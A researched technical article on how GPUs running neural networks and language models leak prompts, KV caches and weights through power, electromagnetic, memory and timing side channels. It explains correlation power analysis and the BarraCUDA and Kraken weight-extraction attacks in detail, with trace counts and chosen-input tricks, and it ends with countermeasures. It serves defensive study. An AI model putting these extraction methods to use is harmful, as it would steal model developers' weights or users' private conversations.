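# Leakage of prompts, responses and model weights from GPUs through physical channels

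## What data a GPU holds and the ways it can leak

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does thousands of small calculations at once. Most large language models run on GPUs. While running a model, the GPU holds three things worth stealing: the user's prompt, the model's response, and the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that define the model and stay fixed while it runs. The operator intends only the response to leave the machine, and only over the network to the person who asked. But the hardware can also leak information in other ways. The current it draws varies with the work it does, its circuits emit electromagnetic radiation, its memory keeps old data until something overwrites it, and its chips pass data to one another over wires that a person in the room can reach. Engineers call a measurable by-product of computation a side channel when it depends on the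 data the machine is processing.

The problem is much older than the GPU. *TEMPEST*, a once-secret article from the US National Security Agency (NSA), traces it to a Bell laboratory during the Second World War. Schneier (2009), in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, attributes the article to Jeffrey Friedman and dates it to the summer of 1972. A researcher testing a cipher machine noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab showed a spike each time the machine stepped, and that he could read the secret message from the spikes. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this mattered in the field, so Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher centre. They recorded signals for an hour and, three or four hours later, produced about 75% of the text. Bell then built a machine that contained its signals, but the casing trapped heat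 and made maintenance harder. The Signal Corps rejected it and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across. After the war the problem was forgotten until 1951, when the CIA read plain text from the same model of machine a quarter of a mile down its signal line. TEMPEST was the cover name for the problem and then became the name of the programme of countermeasures. An early rule told cipher centres either to control 200 feet in every direction, a distance Friedman concedes was arbitrary, or to run at least ten teletypewriters at once so that their signals would mask one another. Whitnall and Oswald's *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* recounts how Kocher and colleagues raised awareness in the late 1990s that a device's power consumption can reveal secrets even when its cipher has a mathematical proof of security, and how this has increasingly worried chip designers and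 certification bodies since.

### One request, step by step

When a user types a question into a chat service, the text arrives in plain form in the memory of the host, the computer with a central processor (CPU) that the GPUs plug into. Software on the host splits the text into tokens, the words or parts of words that the model reads and writes, and replaces each token with an ID number. The host then sends the ID numbers to the GPU, whose memory has held the model's weights since the operator started the service. As *Sangam* (2025) describes, the GPU uses each ID number to look up a list of numbers, called an embedding, in a table that is part of the weights.

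During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. In every layer, the GPU computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The server keeps these in GPU memory, in a store called the KV cache, so that it need not compute them again. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) treats this technique as central to fast inference. Each request has its own cache, which grows with every new token. The cache contains no text, but every entry in it comes from the conversation, so for security purposes it is best treated as a second copy of the prompt. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers and keys and values of 4,096 numbers each, one token takes 2 × 32 × 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, or about half a megabyte, while its text takes only a few bytes. In long conversations, the cache rivals or exceeds the weights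 in size, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

Prefill ends with the first token of the response. Decode then produces the rest, one token per pass through the model, and every pass needs all the weights. A model with 70 billion weights has to read about 140 GB per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that at two terabytes a second, the reading takes 70 milliseconds and the arithmetic half a millisecond. Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, has at most 80 GB of memory, so a model of this size needs at least two of them, and intermediate results cross the links between the GPUs during every pass. Weights and intermediate results move from GPU memory to the arithmetic circuits in small chunks, as *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) explains, and the running sums build up in the chip's registers or, on the newer B200, in a dedicated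 store that *Joule is FLOP* (2026) describes.

At the end of each pass, the last layer outputs the hidden state, a list of numbers from which the model computes its next token. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, write this computation as *z* = *Wh*, where *h* is the hidden state, *W* is a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and *z* is the list of scores. In the small model they studied, Llama 3.2 1B, *h* has 2,048 numbers and *z* has 128,256. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws a token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. The host turns the tokens back into text and sends it to the user. An eavesdropper who learned *h* would have a very good idea of the next token, and would also learn something about the prompt, since the model computes *h* from everything that came before.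 The two phases, prefill and decode, are also visible on an oscilloscope. A trace (one recording of a side-channel signal over time) that Alhalawani and colleagues took from a small computer's radio emissions has one large prefill block followed by four decode blocks, for a response of five tokens.

Data centre servers usually process several users' requests together in one pass, which is called batching. The GPU uses each piece of the weights it reads for the whole batch, but it still has to read every request's KV cache separately, as *RAPID-Serve* (2026) points out. Many data centres also run prefill and decode on different machines, which *HyPAIC* (2026) calls common, so the KV cache has to be sent between them. The sizes and speeds below come from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and are mostly for the A100 and its 2022 successor, the H100.

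| Place | Size and speed | What it holds during a request |
|---|---|---|
| Host memory | 512 GB or more; 32–64 GB/s to the GPU | Prompt and response, as text and as token IDs |
| GPU memory | 80 GB; 2–3.35 TB/s | The weights, or this GPU's share of them, and the KV cache |
| L2 cache, common to the whole chip | 40–60 MB; about 5 TB/s | Passing pieces of weights and KV cache |
| Shared memory, one block per processor cluster | 164–228 KB per cluster; about 19 TB/s in total | The pieces in use at this moment |
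| Registers | About 256 KB per cluster | Single operands and running sums |
| Links between GPUs or machines | Varies | Intermediate results, and sometimes the KV cache |

### Why computing gives off information

A chip represents a bit as a voltage on a wire. Changing the bit requires current to charge or discharge the wire, while a bit that stays the same draws almost none. The current at any instant therefore depends on how many bits are flipping, which side-channel researchers call the Hamming distance. A register that goes from 0000 to 0001 flips one bit, and one that goes from 0000 to 1111 flips four. The changing current produces heat and a changing magnetic field, which an antenna can pick up. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) note in *Kraken* that guesses based on this count have been enough to extract the weights of neural networks.

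A GPU's power draw can depend heavily on the data it processes. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites an experiment in which Bhalachandra and colleagues (2022) had an A100 multiply two matrices of 16,384 by 16,384 numbers, once with fixed values and once with random ones. The steps of the calculation were identical, but the GPU drew 67% more power on average and ran about 4% slower with the random values. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) reports that how much the values change from one row or column to the next matters more than the values themselves, as one would expect if flipping bits is what uses energy.

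Gregersen and colleagues (2024) found that changing the input data could change an A100's power draw by nearly 40% while the average running time stayed the same to the microsecond. They had chosen a matrix size that kept the chip below its power limit. Power can therefore reveal information about the data that timing does not. *Joule is FLOP* reports that heavy matrix work routinely pushes a B200 up to its limit of about 1,000 watts. At that limit, the chip's firmware lowers the clock speed to reduce power, so data that draws more power can also take longer to process.

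Timing can also leak information because two programs on one GPU may share its L2 cache. Reading data from the cache takes about 200 clock cycles, while reading it from GPU memory takes about 400. A program can put data in the cache, wait, and time how long it takes to read the data back to tell whether another program has pushed it out. This requires neither an antenna nor direct access to the other program's data.

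### Four kinds of channel

Surveys classify these leaks differently. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) distinguishes design and configuration flaws, leaks through shared components, physical side channels, and fault injection attacks. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) classifies leaks by their source and then by whether the attacker needs to be near the machine. Grouping them by what the attacker obtains is more useful for tracing how prompts and weights escape, and it gives four kinds: emissions, leftover data, contention and physical taps. This grouping excludes fault injection because it works by disturbing the machine.

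Emissions are the oldest kind of leak. They include radio waves, variations in power draw, heat and sound, and Crypto Museum's list of recognised TEMPEST phenomena adds seismic and optical emissions. An attacker measures a noisy physical quantity that depends on the data and has to infer the data from it. It isn't obvious whether this is easier on a GPU or a CPU. Wang and Oswald argue that GPUs tend to give off more observable signals because they use more power and move more data. Horvath and colleagues point out that a GPU does so many calculations at once that each one is hard to isolate, but they add that neighbouring calculations often use the same weights, so an attacker who models them together can recover some of the signal. Both points seem right, and which effect matters more will depend on the chip and the measuring equipment.

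When a program releases memory, its data stays there until something overwrites it. If the system doesn't clear the memory first, the next program to receive it can read the leftover data directly, without having to reconstruct it. Wang and Oswald write that CPUs generally enforce stricter isolation and that GPUs have historically lacked such safeguards. This kind of leak is an ordinary defect that a vendor can fix with an update, whereas an update can't change the physics of a transistor.

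Contention requires the attacker to be a co-tenant, that is, another customer whose programs run on the same physical hardware. The cache timing in the example above is one form of it. Contention mostly reveals when the victim's programs ran, how much memory they touched and in what order. That is often enough to recover a model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), and Mohammadi and colleagues list several attacks that did so, but it is far from enough to recover the words of a conversation. How much a co-tenant can see depends on how the cloud provider divides the GPU. Wang and Oswald describe one Nvidia sharing mode that doesn't separate the programs' address spaces, and another that gives each customer its own compute cores, memory and cache.

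A physical tap is a direct connection to a machine's wires, such as those between the host's processor and its memory modules. The attacker sees the actual bits as they pass, so encryption is the natural defence, and the protection depends on how good the encryption is. Somebody has to open the machine to attach the tap.

In the leaks described so far, the victim gives away data unintentionally, but a covert channel has a deliberate sender. Wang and Oswald describe it as an unauthorised pathway between two processes, with a "trojan" that transmits and a "spy" that listens. For example, an attacker might slip a tampered library onto a server with no outside connection. The library can read the prompts but can't send them over a network, so it might alternate the GPU between hard work and idleness in a pattern that someone can pick up from the power line. The same hardware can serve as a side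 channel and as a covert channel, and Wang and Oswald class covert channels as a subtype of side channel. But a trojan can pick the clearest signal available, repeat itself and correct errors, so the speed of a covert channel is a poor guide to how fast a chat server would leak unintentionally through the same component.

### Weights repeat, conversations mostly don't

The most important difference between the three targets is how often an eavesdropper can observe them. Averaging *n* recordings of the same calculation preserves the part of the signal that depends on the data and reduces the random noise by a factor of √*n*, so ten thousand recordings cut the noise a hundredfold. Weights are well suited to this because every pass reuses them. At 70 milliseconds per pass, a server uses the same weights about 50,000 times an hour. The attacker can also send their own prompts, and so know what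 the weights were multiplying at the time. Horvath and colleagues add that each weight is applied separately to every input token within a single pass, and they combine these uses to reduce the number of recordings needed.

A given conversation usually happens once, and the hidden states that produced the model's answer never recur in quite the same form. An eavesdropper therefore cannot get a second recording of them by waiting.

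An attacker can get around this by doing the averaging beforehand. In a profiling attack, the attacker first learns how the signal relates to the data on a device they control, then applies that knowledge to a single recording from the victim. Alhalawani and colleagues collected 2,415 traces for each of 50 words before trying to recognise those words in traces they had held back. Public model weights help the attacker a great deal, because the attacker can then run an exact copy of the model. The line between repeated and one-time data is also somewhat blurred. Decode reads the whole KV cache again for every new token, so a 500-token answer moves the prompt's keys and values through the chip about 500 times, though each time in combination with something new. A standing instruction that the operator puts in front of every conversation also repeats, which makes it much more like a weight than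 a private message.

### The standard leakage test

Before anyone builds an attack, they normally check whether the signal depends on the data at all. The usual method is Test Vector Leakage Assessment, which Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015), in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, set out for cryptographic devices; Whitnall and Oswald date its first presentation to a 2011 workshop. The tester records one set of traces while the device processes the same input over and over, and another set while it processes random inputs. For each instant in the traces, the tester then computes Welch's *t*-statistic,

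*t* = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A / number in A + variance of B / number in B),

which is the difference between the two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference. If *t* lies beyond +4.5 or −4.5, the tester concludes that the device leaks at that instant. With no real difference and a large sample, chance alone produces such a value about 6.8 times in a million, as Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, calculate. Goodwill and colleagues also ask for a complete second experiment, and fail the device only if both cross the line at the same instant and in the same direction. An unprotected smart card in their trials reached 74.9 and failed after four minutes of recording. A chip with countermeasures stayed below 4 in every test that its mode of operation allowed.

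Horvath and colleagues tested a GPU running a neural network for leakage twice, once comparing fixed with random inputs and once comparing fixed with random weights, because a device might leak one and not the other.

A pass means that the test found no difference in the averages at any single instant, for the inputs and number of traces used. Leaks that fall outside any of these conditions can be missed. *Rosita++* (2021) stresses that the result depends on the chosen inputs and the number of traces, and Whitnall and Oswald give a formula for the number needed. If *d* is the size of the leak relative to the noise, the total is 4(*a* + *b*)²/*d*², where *a* is the threshold and *b* depends on how sure the tester wants to be of catching the leak. For a leak one hundredth the size of the noise, a threshold of 4.5 and an 80% chance of catching it, the test needs about 1.1 million traces. The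 international standard built on this test, ISO/IEC 17825, prescribes 10,000 or 100,000 depending on the security level, although with a much looser threshold. An attacker who can watch the same weights for a month can collect more traces than the standard prescribes.

It matters just as much that the standard test compares only averages, one instant at a time. *Rosita* (2019) notes that the test misses leaks that appear only when an attacker combines several points in time. Mikulec and colleagues compared the whole distribution of measurements from a small neural network that shuffled the order of its calculations as a defence. They found leaks where the standard test had stayed below its threshold, and they recovered part of a weight using points chosen by their own method. Standaert (2017), in *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, objects more generally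 that evaluators sometimes use the test to call a device "safe" without defining the word.

A failed test also needs careful interpretation, because the threshold of 4.5 assumes a single comparison and traces from a language model are very long. Alhalawani and colleagues recorded traces of about 11.25 million points each, so even a device that leaked nothing would cross the threshold at about 77 points per trace on average. Their measurements cross it consistently, which is better evidence than one or two isolated crossings. They also recovered some tokens, which is stronger evidence that the signal carries them.

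## Weights recovered with a probe held over the chip

A leakage test can show only that a GPU's emissions depend on its weights. To recover the weights, an attacker must try possible values and score each one against the recordings. The usual method is correlation power analysis, which cryptographers published in 2004 and other researchers applied to neural networks in microcontrollers in 2019. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used it on a GPU in *BarraCUDA*, and they know of no earlier work that recovered weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. The peer-reviewed version appeared at USENIX Security in 2025. *Kraken* (Horvath and colleagues, March 2026), by much the same group, attacks the faster circuits that language models rely on.

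Both attacks targeted Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers built into products such as robots and cameras. The attackers recovered between a few hundred and a few thousand weights from convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

### Correlation power analysis

The attack works because the chip multiplies a secret weight by an input that the attacker knows. The attacker guesses the weight, calculates the product, and predicts how much energy the chip would use to store it. They do this for many inputs, check whether the recordings rise and fall with the predictions, and then try the next guess.

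In this example, a chip holds one 8-bit weight, which can have 256 values. Its true value is 11. The chip multiplies the weight by an input and writes the product into a register that held zero, so the number of bits that flip equals the number of ones in the product. With an input of 5, the product is 55, or 110111 in binary, so five bits flip. The attacker feeds in five inputs and records the signal strength during each write. The readings below are invented and include a little noise. The last four columns show the number of flips expected for each guess.

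| Input | Reading | If the weight is 9 | If it is 10 | If it is 11 | If it is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 13.7 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 20.5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 17.6 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 23 | 24.2 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Correlation with the readings | | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.996 | 0.66 |

The bottom row is Pearson's correlation coefficient,

*r* = Σ(*h* − mean of *h*)(*t* − mean of *t*) / √(Σ(*h* − mean of *h*)² × Σ(*t* − mean of *t*)²),

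where *h* is the predicted number of flips and *t* is the reading. It equals 1 when the two move in perfect step, whatever their units, so the attacker doesn't need to know how strong a signal one flipped bit produces. Five inputs are too few to rank all 256 candidates reliably, because some wrong guesses will fit well by luck.

In this example, more inputs can't distinguish a weight of 11 from 22, 44 or 88. Doubling a number in binary shifts its digits one place to the left and leaves the number of ones unchanged, so all four weights predict the same number of flips for every input. The attacker can tell these weights apart by looking at the next step of the calculation, because networks add up many products in the same register. If the first input was 1 and the next product is 5, a weight of 11 takes the register from 11 to 16, which flips four bits, while a weight of 22 takes it from 22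 to 27, which flips three. This ambiguity is probably part of why Horvath and colleagues found the first weight in a kernel (the small grid of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image) hard to recover by itself. They recommend attacking the first two weights together.

Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, had a similar problem on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The signal from loading the next input masked the signal from storing the first product. They therefore attacked the change from the first running sum to the second, which meant guessing two 8-bit weights at once, or 65,536 combinations. With a single multiplier running, about 20,000 traces were enough to rank the correct pair first.

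A real attacker also doesn't know when the chip stores the result, so they calculate the correlation at many instants along the trace. The rank of the correct candidate measures the attack's progress as traces accumulate, with rank 0 meaning the highest correlation. With *n* traces, chance correlations scatter around zero by about 1/√*n*. At 100,000 traces that is about 0.003, so a correct guess can stand out with a correlation of only about 0.015. The required number of traces grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so if the signal halves relative to the noise, the attacker needs about four times as many.

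Parallel hardware is difficult to attack because the attacker can predict the energy used by the target multiplier, but can't predict the variation added by the others without knowing their weights. Brosch and colleagues built arrays of multipliers that all received the same input and each applied a different weight. In simulations without measurement noise, the attack failed beyond about 15 multipliers. On the real chip, with 100,000 traces of total power consumption, it failed once eight ran in parallel. A GPU does far more than eight multiplications at once, so its total power consumption is a poor signal for recovering weights. The attacker needs a small probe that picks up nearby circuits much more strongly than distant ones.

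### BarraCUDA and the running sums

At each position on the image, a convolutional network multiplies the kernel's weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The chip can't do this in a single step, so it stores a series of running sums, each depending on one more weight than the last. BarraCUDA attacks these sums in order. Once the attacker has the first weight, the second sum has only one unknown weight, and so on through the kernel. After recovering a whole layer's weights, the attacker can calculate that layer's outputs and use them as the known inputs for attacking the next layer.

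Horváth and colleagues began with a small network on the Jetson Nano. It had two layers, each with five weights and one bias (a constant added to the sum). They collected 15 million traces over ten days. The weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers assumed to lie between −5 and 5, which left 35,330 candidates for each. For a weight whose true value was −1.22, the leading candidate after 3.2 million traces was −1.212. The true value ranked 106th at that point and needed more than 5 million traces to reach first place. Horváth and colleagues suspect that the exponent, which sets the rough size of a number, leaks more than the digits that refine it. The approximate value of −1.212 would probably be enough for an attacker who only wants a working copy of the network.

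A later version of the paper reports an attack on EfficientNet-B0, a real image-recognition network with millions of parameters. On the Jetson Nano, the attack recovered 9,564 parameters from the network's first two layers, using up to 20 million traces. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, it recovered 316 parameters from the first layer, this time with 8-bit weights, and needed 300,000 traces on average.

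The attack still worked with 500,000 traces when the batch size rose from one input to 16, which increased the number of threads in the first layer from 512 to 7,232. A thread is a single sequence of instructions, and a small GPU can run only so many at once, so most of the extra threads lengthened the calculation without adding much noise at any one instant. A bigger batch also applies each weight to more inputs, which gives the attacker more sums to work with. Horváth and colleagues suggested exploiting this but left it for later work.

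They reported their findings to Nvidia in September 2023. Two months later Nvidia classified the problem as low severity and advised users to prevent physical access to their systems.

### Kraken models the whole warp

BarraCUDA targeted the GPU's general-purpose cores. On Nvidia's newer GPUs, a language model does most of its arithmetic, which is large matrix multiplications, on Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction. Tensor Cores are much faster, but they are also noisier for an attacker who models a single thread, because more results change at once.

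Kraken targeted a two-layer network on the Jetson Orin Nano, with 32 kernels of 3 by 3 INT8 (8-bit integer) weights in each layer. Horvath and colleagues attacked the first layer, which has 32 × 9 = 288 weights. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so they photographed the structures inside the chip to find its streaming multiprocessors, the clusters that do the GPU's calculations. This meant they didn't have to scan the entire chip blindly. Each multiprocessor has four sections with their own registers and Tensor Core, and they held the probe above or close to one of these sections.

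A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps. When a warp executes one of these Tensor Core instructions, it multiplies 16 rows of inputs by the weights of eight kernels and stores 128 sums. For any one weight, 16 of the 128 depend on it, one for each row of inputs. BarraCUDA would have modelled one of them and treated the other 127 as noise. Kraken adds up the predicted bit flips of all 16:

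*P* = HD(old sum 1, new sum 1) + … + HD(old sum 16, new sum 16),

where HD is the Hamming distance. The attacker still guesses only one weight, because the inputs are known and the weight is the same in every row. This is the opposite of the situation that defeated Brosch and colleagues, where the parallel calculations shared the input and each had its own secret weight.

If all 128 sums contribute equally and independently to the signal, a model of one sum explains 1/128 of the variation and a model of 16 explains 16/128. The correlation is then √16, or four, times as high, and the attacker needs a sixteenth of the traces. This is an upper limit on the gain, since the probe won't pick up all the registers equally well.

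The other advance is to combine signals from different points in a trace where the same weight is used. The first layer ran on 16 warps, four on each of four multiprocessors, and each multiprocessor applied all the weights to its own share of the inputs. Kraken takes the signal at two instants, *t*₁ and *t*₂, when different warps use the same weight, and correlates (*t*₁ + *t*₂)² with the sum of the two predictions. Horvath and colleagues chose the square because it worked best in their experiments. They call the method a higher-order attack, a term from cryptography, where attackers combine several instants to defeat a defence that splits each secret into random parts. There is no such defence here, so the only purpose is to reduce the number of traces needed. When three instants were combined, one of the weights reached rank 0 just after 10,000 traces.

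They recovered all 288 weights. Every active multiprocessor leaked some weights, but not every one leaked all 288. The paper inconsistently gives both 300,000 and 100,000 as the average number of traces needed with the warp model. The figure of 10,000 is for a single weight under the higher-order attack, not an average.

| | BarraCUDA, Jetson Nano | BarraCUDA, Jetson Orin Nano | Kraken, Jetson Orin Nano |
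|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits attacked | General-purpose cores | General-purpose cores | Tensor Cores |
| Clock speed | About 920 MHz | 625 MHz | 920 MHz |
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 8-bit integer |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 in two layers | 316 in one layer | 288 in one layer |
| Traces needed | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | 300,000 or 100,000 on average |

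BarraCUDA needed 300,000 traces on average on the same board and with the same weight format as Kraken. That is a fairer baseline than the "millions of traces" that Kraken cites for BarraCUDA. Measured against it, Kraken reduces the number of traces threefold at best, and there may be no reduction if 300,000 is also the right figure for Kraken. The attack has still improved, since it needed no more traces on noisier circuits running at a clock speed about 50% higher.

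### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs physical possession of the device for a while. Removing the Orin Nano's cooler exposes the silicon, because the package has no metal lid. On the older Jetson Nano, Horváth and colleagues got their cleanest signal between two capacitors next to the chip, so a bare die isn't always necessary, but the probe must be very close. At BarraCUDA's original pace of 15 million traces in ten days, recording 100,000 traces takes about an hour and a half.

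The attacker must also know the architecture, which both studies assume they have already obtained by other means. They must also know how the software arranges the calculation, because the predictions depend on which sums are held in which registers. The Jetson boards run networks through TensorRT, Nvidia's closed-source software, and the researchers worked out the arrangement by disassembling the compiled code.

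Finally, the attacker has to know the inputs and sometimes choose them as well. BarraCUDA's attack on a first convolutional layer with 8-bit weights didn't require choosing them, because each running sum there took in only one new weight. In Kraken's target, each stored sum takes in four new weights of a kernel at once, and guessing all four means 2³² combinations, about 4.3 billion. Kraken sets three of the four inputs to zero, which removes three weights from the sum and leaves 256 guesses. The attacker can do this in the first layer, but deeper layers receive their inputs from earlier ones. BarraCUDA faced the same 2³² combinations in deeper layers and stopped after one layer of 8-bit weights. It suggests, but doesn't test, keeping only the traces in which the three inputs happen to be zero. Zeros should be fairly common because many networks replace negative values with zero. If each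 input were zero half the time, one trace in eight would qualify, and 300,000 useful traces would require 2.4 million recordings.

Someone who buys a product with a model inside it can easily meet these conditions. The buyer owns the board, can open it, and can feed it any images for as long as they like. The company that trained the model has little control over this.

### From 288 weights to billions

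Scaling the attack from hundreds of weights to billions affects recording and computing very differently. One set of traces covers many weights because each trace contains every multiplication the probe can pick up. All the units in a layer receive the same inputs, so even the chosen-input attack can reuse its recordings for every unit. Horváth and colleagues expect the number of traces not to grow with the number of layers, at least for 16-bit weights. Because a larger GPU has more multiprocessors, they suggest recording with several probes in parallel, which raises the cost of the equipment.

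The computing, on the other hand, grows with every weight. It also grows with the number of guesses per weight, and here a language model is much worse than Kraken's small network. Horvath and colleagues work through the case of Llama 3.2 1B, whose weights are 16-bit numbers. Each stored sum depends on eight of them, so guessing all eight at once would mean 128 bits, which is hopeless. They instead split the sum into the part that depends on the target weight and a remainder that the attacker holds constant:

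*s* = *w*₈*x*₈ + (*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₇*x*₇).

The attacker then guesses the target weight and the remainder together, without needing to know the seven weights that went into the remainder. The remainder is a 32-bit number. By the paper's count, a weight in the model's first layer has only 5,106 plausible values, or about 12 bits. The two together make 44 bits, or about 17.6 trillion guesses for each weight.

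Kraken's 288 weights took 288 × 256 = 73,728 guesses. A billion weights, with 44 bits to guess for each, would take 1.8 × 10²² guesses. If the attacker compares each guess with 100,000 traces at a single instant, using one multiplication and one addition per trace, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Training a model of the same size takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, or 6 × 10²² for ten trillion tokens. Stealing the model this way would take nearly 60,000 times as much arithmetic as training it. The ratio is the same for a larger model, since both totals grow in proportion to the number of weights. Real attacks also test many instants in each trace, so they would need even more arithmetic.

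But almost all of this computation comes from the 32-bit remainder. An attacker who could observe each product separately would need only the 5,106 guesses per weight, and the total for a billion weights would fall to about 10¹⁸ operations. A single modern data-centre GPU can do that in well under a day. However, nobody has yet shown how to read the individual products inside a Tensor Core. Horvath and colleagues say it is unclear how the circuit forms its internal sums, and they leave the question for future work. As a safeguard, I would trust the huge number above much less than the fact that this problem is unsolved.

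A more efficient search could also greatly reduce the guessing. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered a complete 32-bit weight by first comparing candidates for only its most significant bits, then refining the best ones. Their profiling attack targeted a 7.37 MHz microcontroller that performed one calculation at a time. After profiling with 50,000 traces, they recovered the exact value 99% of the time from 171 traces of the target. They attacked a single weight and used the same physical board for profiling and attack, so the result is only weak direct evidence about GPUs. Still, it suggests that an attacker might need less than 44 bits of blind guessing.

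The calculation for Llama 3.2 1B has a more basic problem. It requires the attacker to vary one input while the other seven stay the same. A user of a language model can't do this, because they can only choose tokens, and each token's fixed embedding sets all eight inputs together. Horvath and colleagues acknowledge this and mention laser fault attacks, which use light to force values inside the chip, as a possible way round it. They concede that this may not be very practical and that an attacker would have to target the individual multiplications instead.

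### Stealing only the fine-tuning

Horvath and colleagues respond to the problem of scale by arguing that an attacker may not need all the weights. Many companies adapt a public model with Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The attacker can download the public model and only has to steal the additional weights.

LoRA replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. The narrow dimension, called the rank, is often a small number such as 8. At that rank, *B* and *A* together have 2 × 8 × 2,048 = 32,768 weights for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, less than 1% of the matrix's 4.2 million. If a company adapts one such matrix in each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, the attacker has to recover about 524,000 weights. At 44 bits each and with 100,000 traces, that takes about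 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or three weeks on a thousand GPUs that each do a thousand trillion operations a second. A state or a large company could afford this, so the argument is sound as far as computing is concerned.

The added weights may not be separately recoverable. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes how users commonly merge the adapter into the base model before deploying it. The GPU then holds only the sum *W* + *BA*, in which every weight may differ slightly from the public one. The attack could still work, since a rank-8 matrix like *BA* is normally determined by eight of its rows and eight of its columns, which is again about 32,700 numbers. Each merged weight should also lie close to its public value, which narrows the search. However, the differences may be so small that rounding to 16 bits removes part of them, and the attacker would need nearly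 every digit of each weight, so an approximate value like BarraCUDA's −1.212 would be useless.

LoRA also doesn't let the attacker vary the inputs one at a time. None of these experiments recovered a LoRA weight. The near-field results all come from small convolutional networks. Kraken measured a language model only with an antenna at a distance, and used those measurements to rank candidates for a few individual weights.

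The argument doesn't apply to a company that trained its own model and never published it. The attacker then has no public copy to start from and, as Horvath and colleagues say, must recover every weight. So LoRA makes the attack more plausible against the many firms that customise open models, but it doesn't help an attacker steal the most expensive models, which are the most attractive targets.

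### Countermeasures

Both studies propose defences without measuring how well they work. One is to randomly shuffle the order of the multiplications each time the network runs, so the attacker doesn't know which weight is being used at a given instant. If a kernel's nine weights come in random order, the target weight is used at a given instant only one time in nine, so the correlation drops ninefold and the attacker needs about 81 times as many traces. Adding up the signal over all nine instants reduces that to about nine times as many. In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues already do something similar on a small scale, averaging the signal over three to five cycles because the GPU's scheduler doesn't always run a warp in the same clock cycle. An attacker with enough time can therefore overcome shuffling, and Mikulec and colleagues found leaks in a network that used it.

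Masking goes further by having the chip pick a new random number *r* for each run, calculate *rx* and (*w* − *r*)*x* separately, and add the results. Neither part alone reveals anything about *w*, so ordinary correlation power analysis fails, and the attacker has to combine the two parts in a higher-order attack, in the original, cryptographic sense. Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications. Horváth and colleagues warn that the slowdown may be unacceptable in real-time systems, and it would also be very expensive for a company that pays for thousands of GPUs.

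They also propose a defence with less overhead for convolutional layers, in which the software starts the running sum from the bias instead of starting from zero and adding the bias at the end. The attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the search from 16 to 32 bits. This works only for 16-bit networks, because in the 8-bit ones the bias is a 32-bit floating-point number and can't go into the integer register that holds the sum. It also slows down only the start of the attack, since the attacker knows the bias after recovering the first pair.

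Shielding and added noise are the traditional defences against electromagnetic leakage, and both would reduce what a probe picks up. Horvath and colleagues expect a metal enclosure to protect against an antenna at a distance, but they are less hopeful about a probe over the chip, because an attacker who owns the device can remove the enclosure.

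## Model structure read by antenna from a distance

The attacks on weights need a known architecture. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSpy, an attack that recovered much of a model's architecture with an antenna a few metres from the computer, without touching the machine or sending it anything. The attack works on gaming graphics cards and does not recover weights, prompts or responses.

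### Carrier waves and memory traffic

Several circuits in a GPU repeat the same action at a steady rate. The memory clock sets the pace at which data moves in and out of memory, refresh circuits rewrite the memory before its contents fade, and voltage regulators switch rapidly on and off to supply the low voltage the chip needs. Each emits a radio wave, called a carrier, at its own frequency.

The strength of a carrier varies with the work the GPU does. A regulator that delivers more current emits a stronger wave, and memory accesses change the strength of the memory clock's signal. AM radio carries sound in the same way. In simplified form the signal is

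*s*(*t*) = *A*(*t*) cos(2π*ft*),

where *f* is the carrier frequency and *A*(*t*) rises and falls with the GPU's activity. A receiver tuned to *f* discards the fast oscillation and keeps *A*(*t*). The carrier may oscillate billions of times a second, but a network's layers follow one another over fractions of a millisecond to many milliseconds, so a fairly slow recording of *A*(*t*) is enough to follow them.

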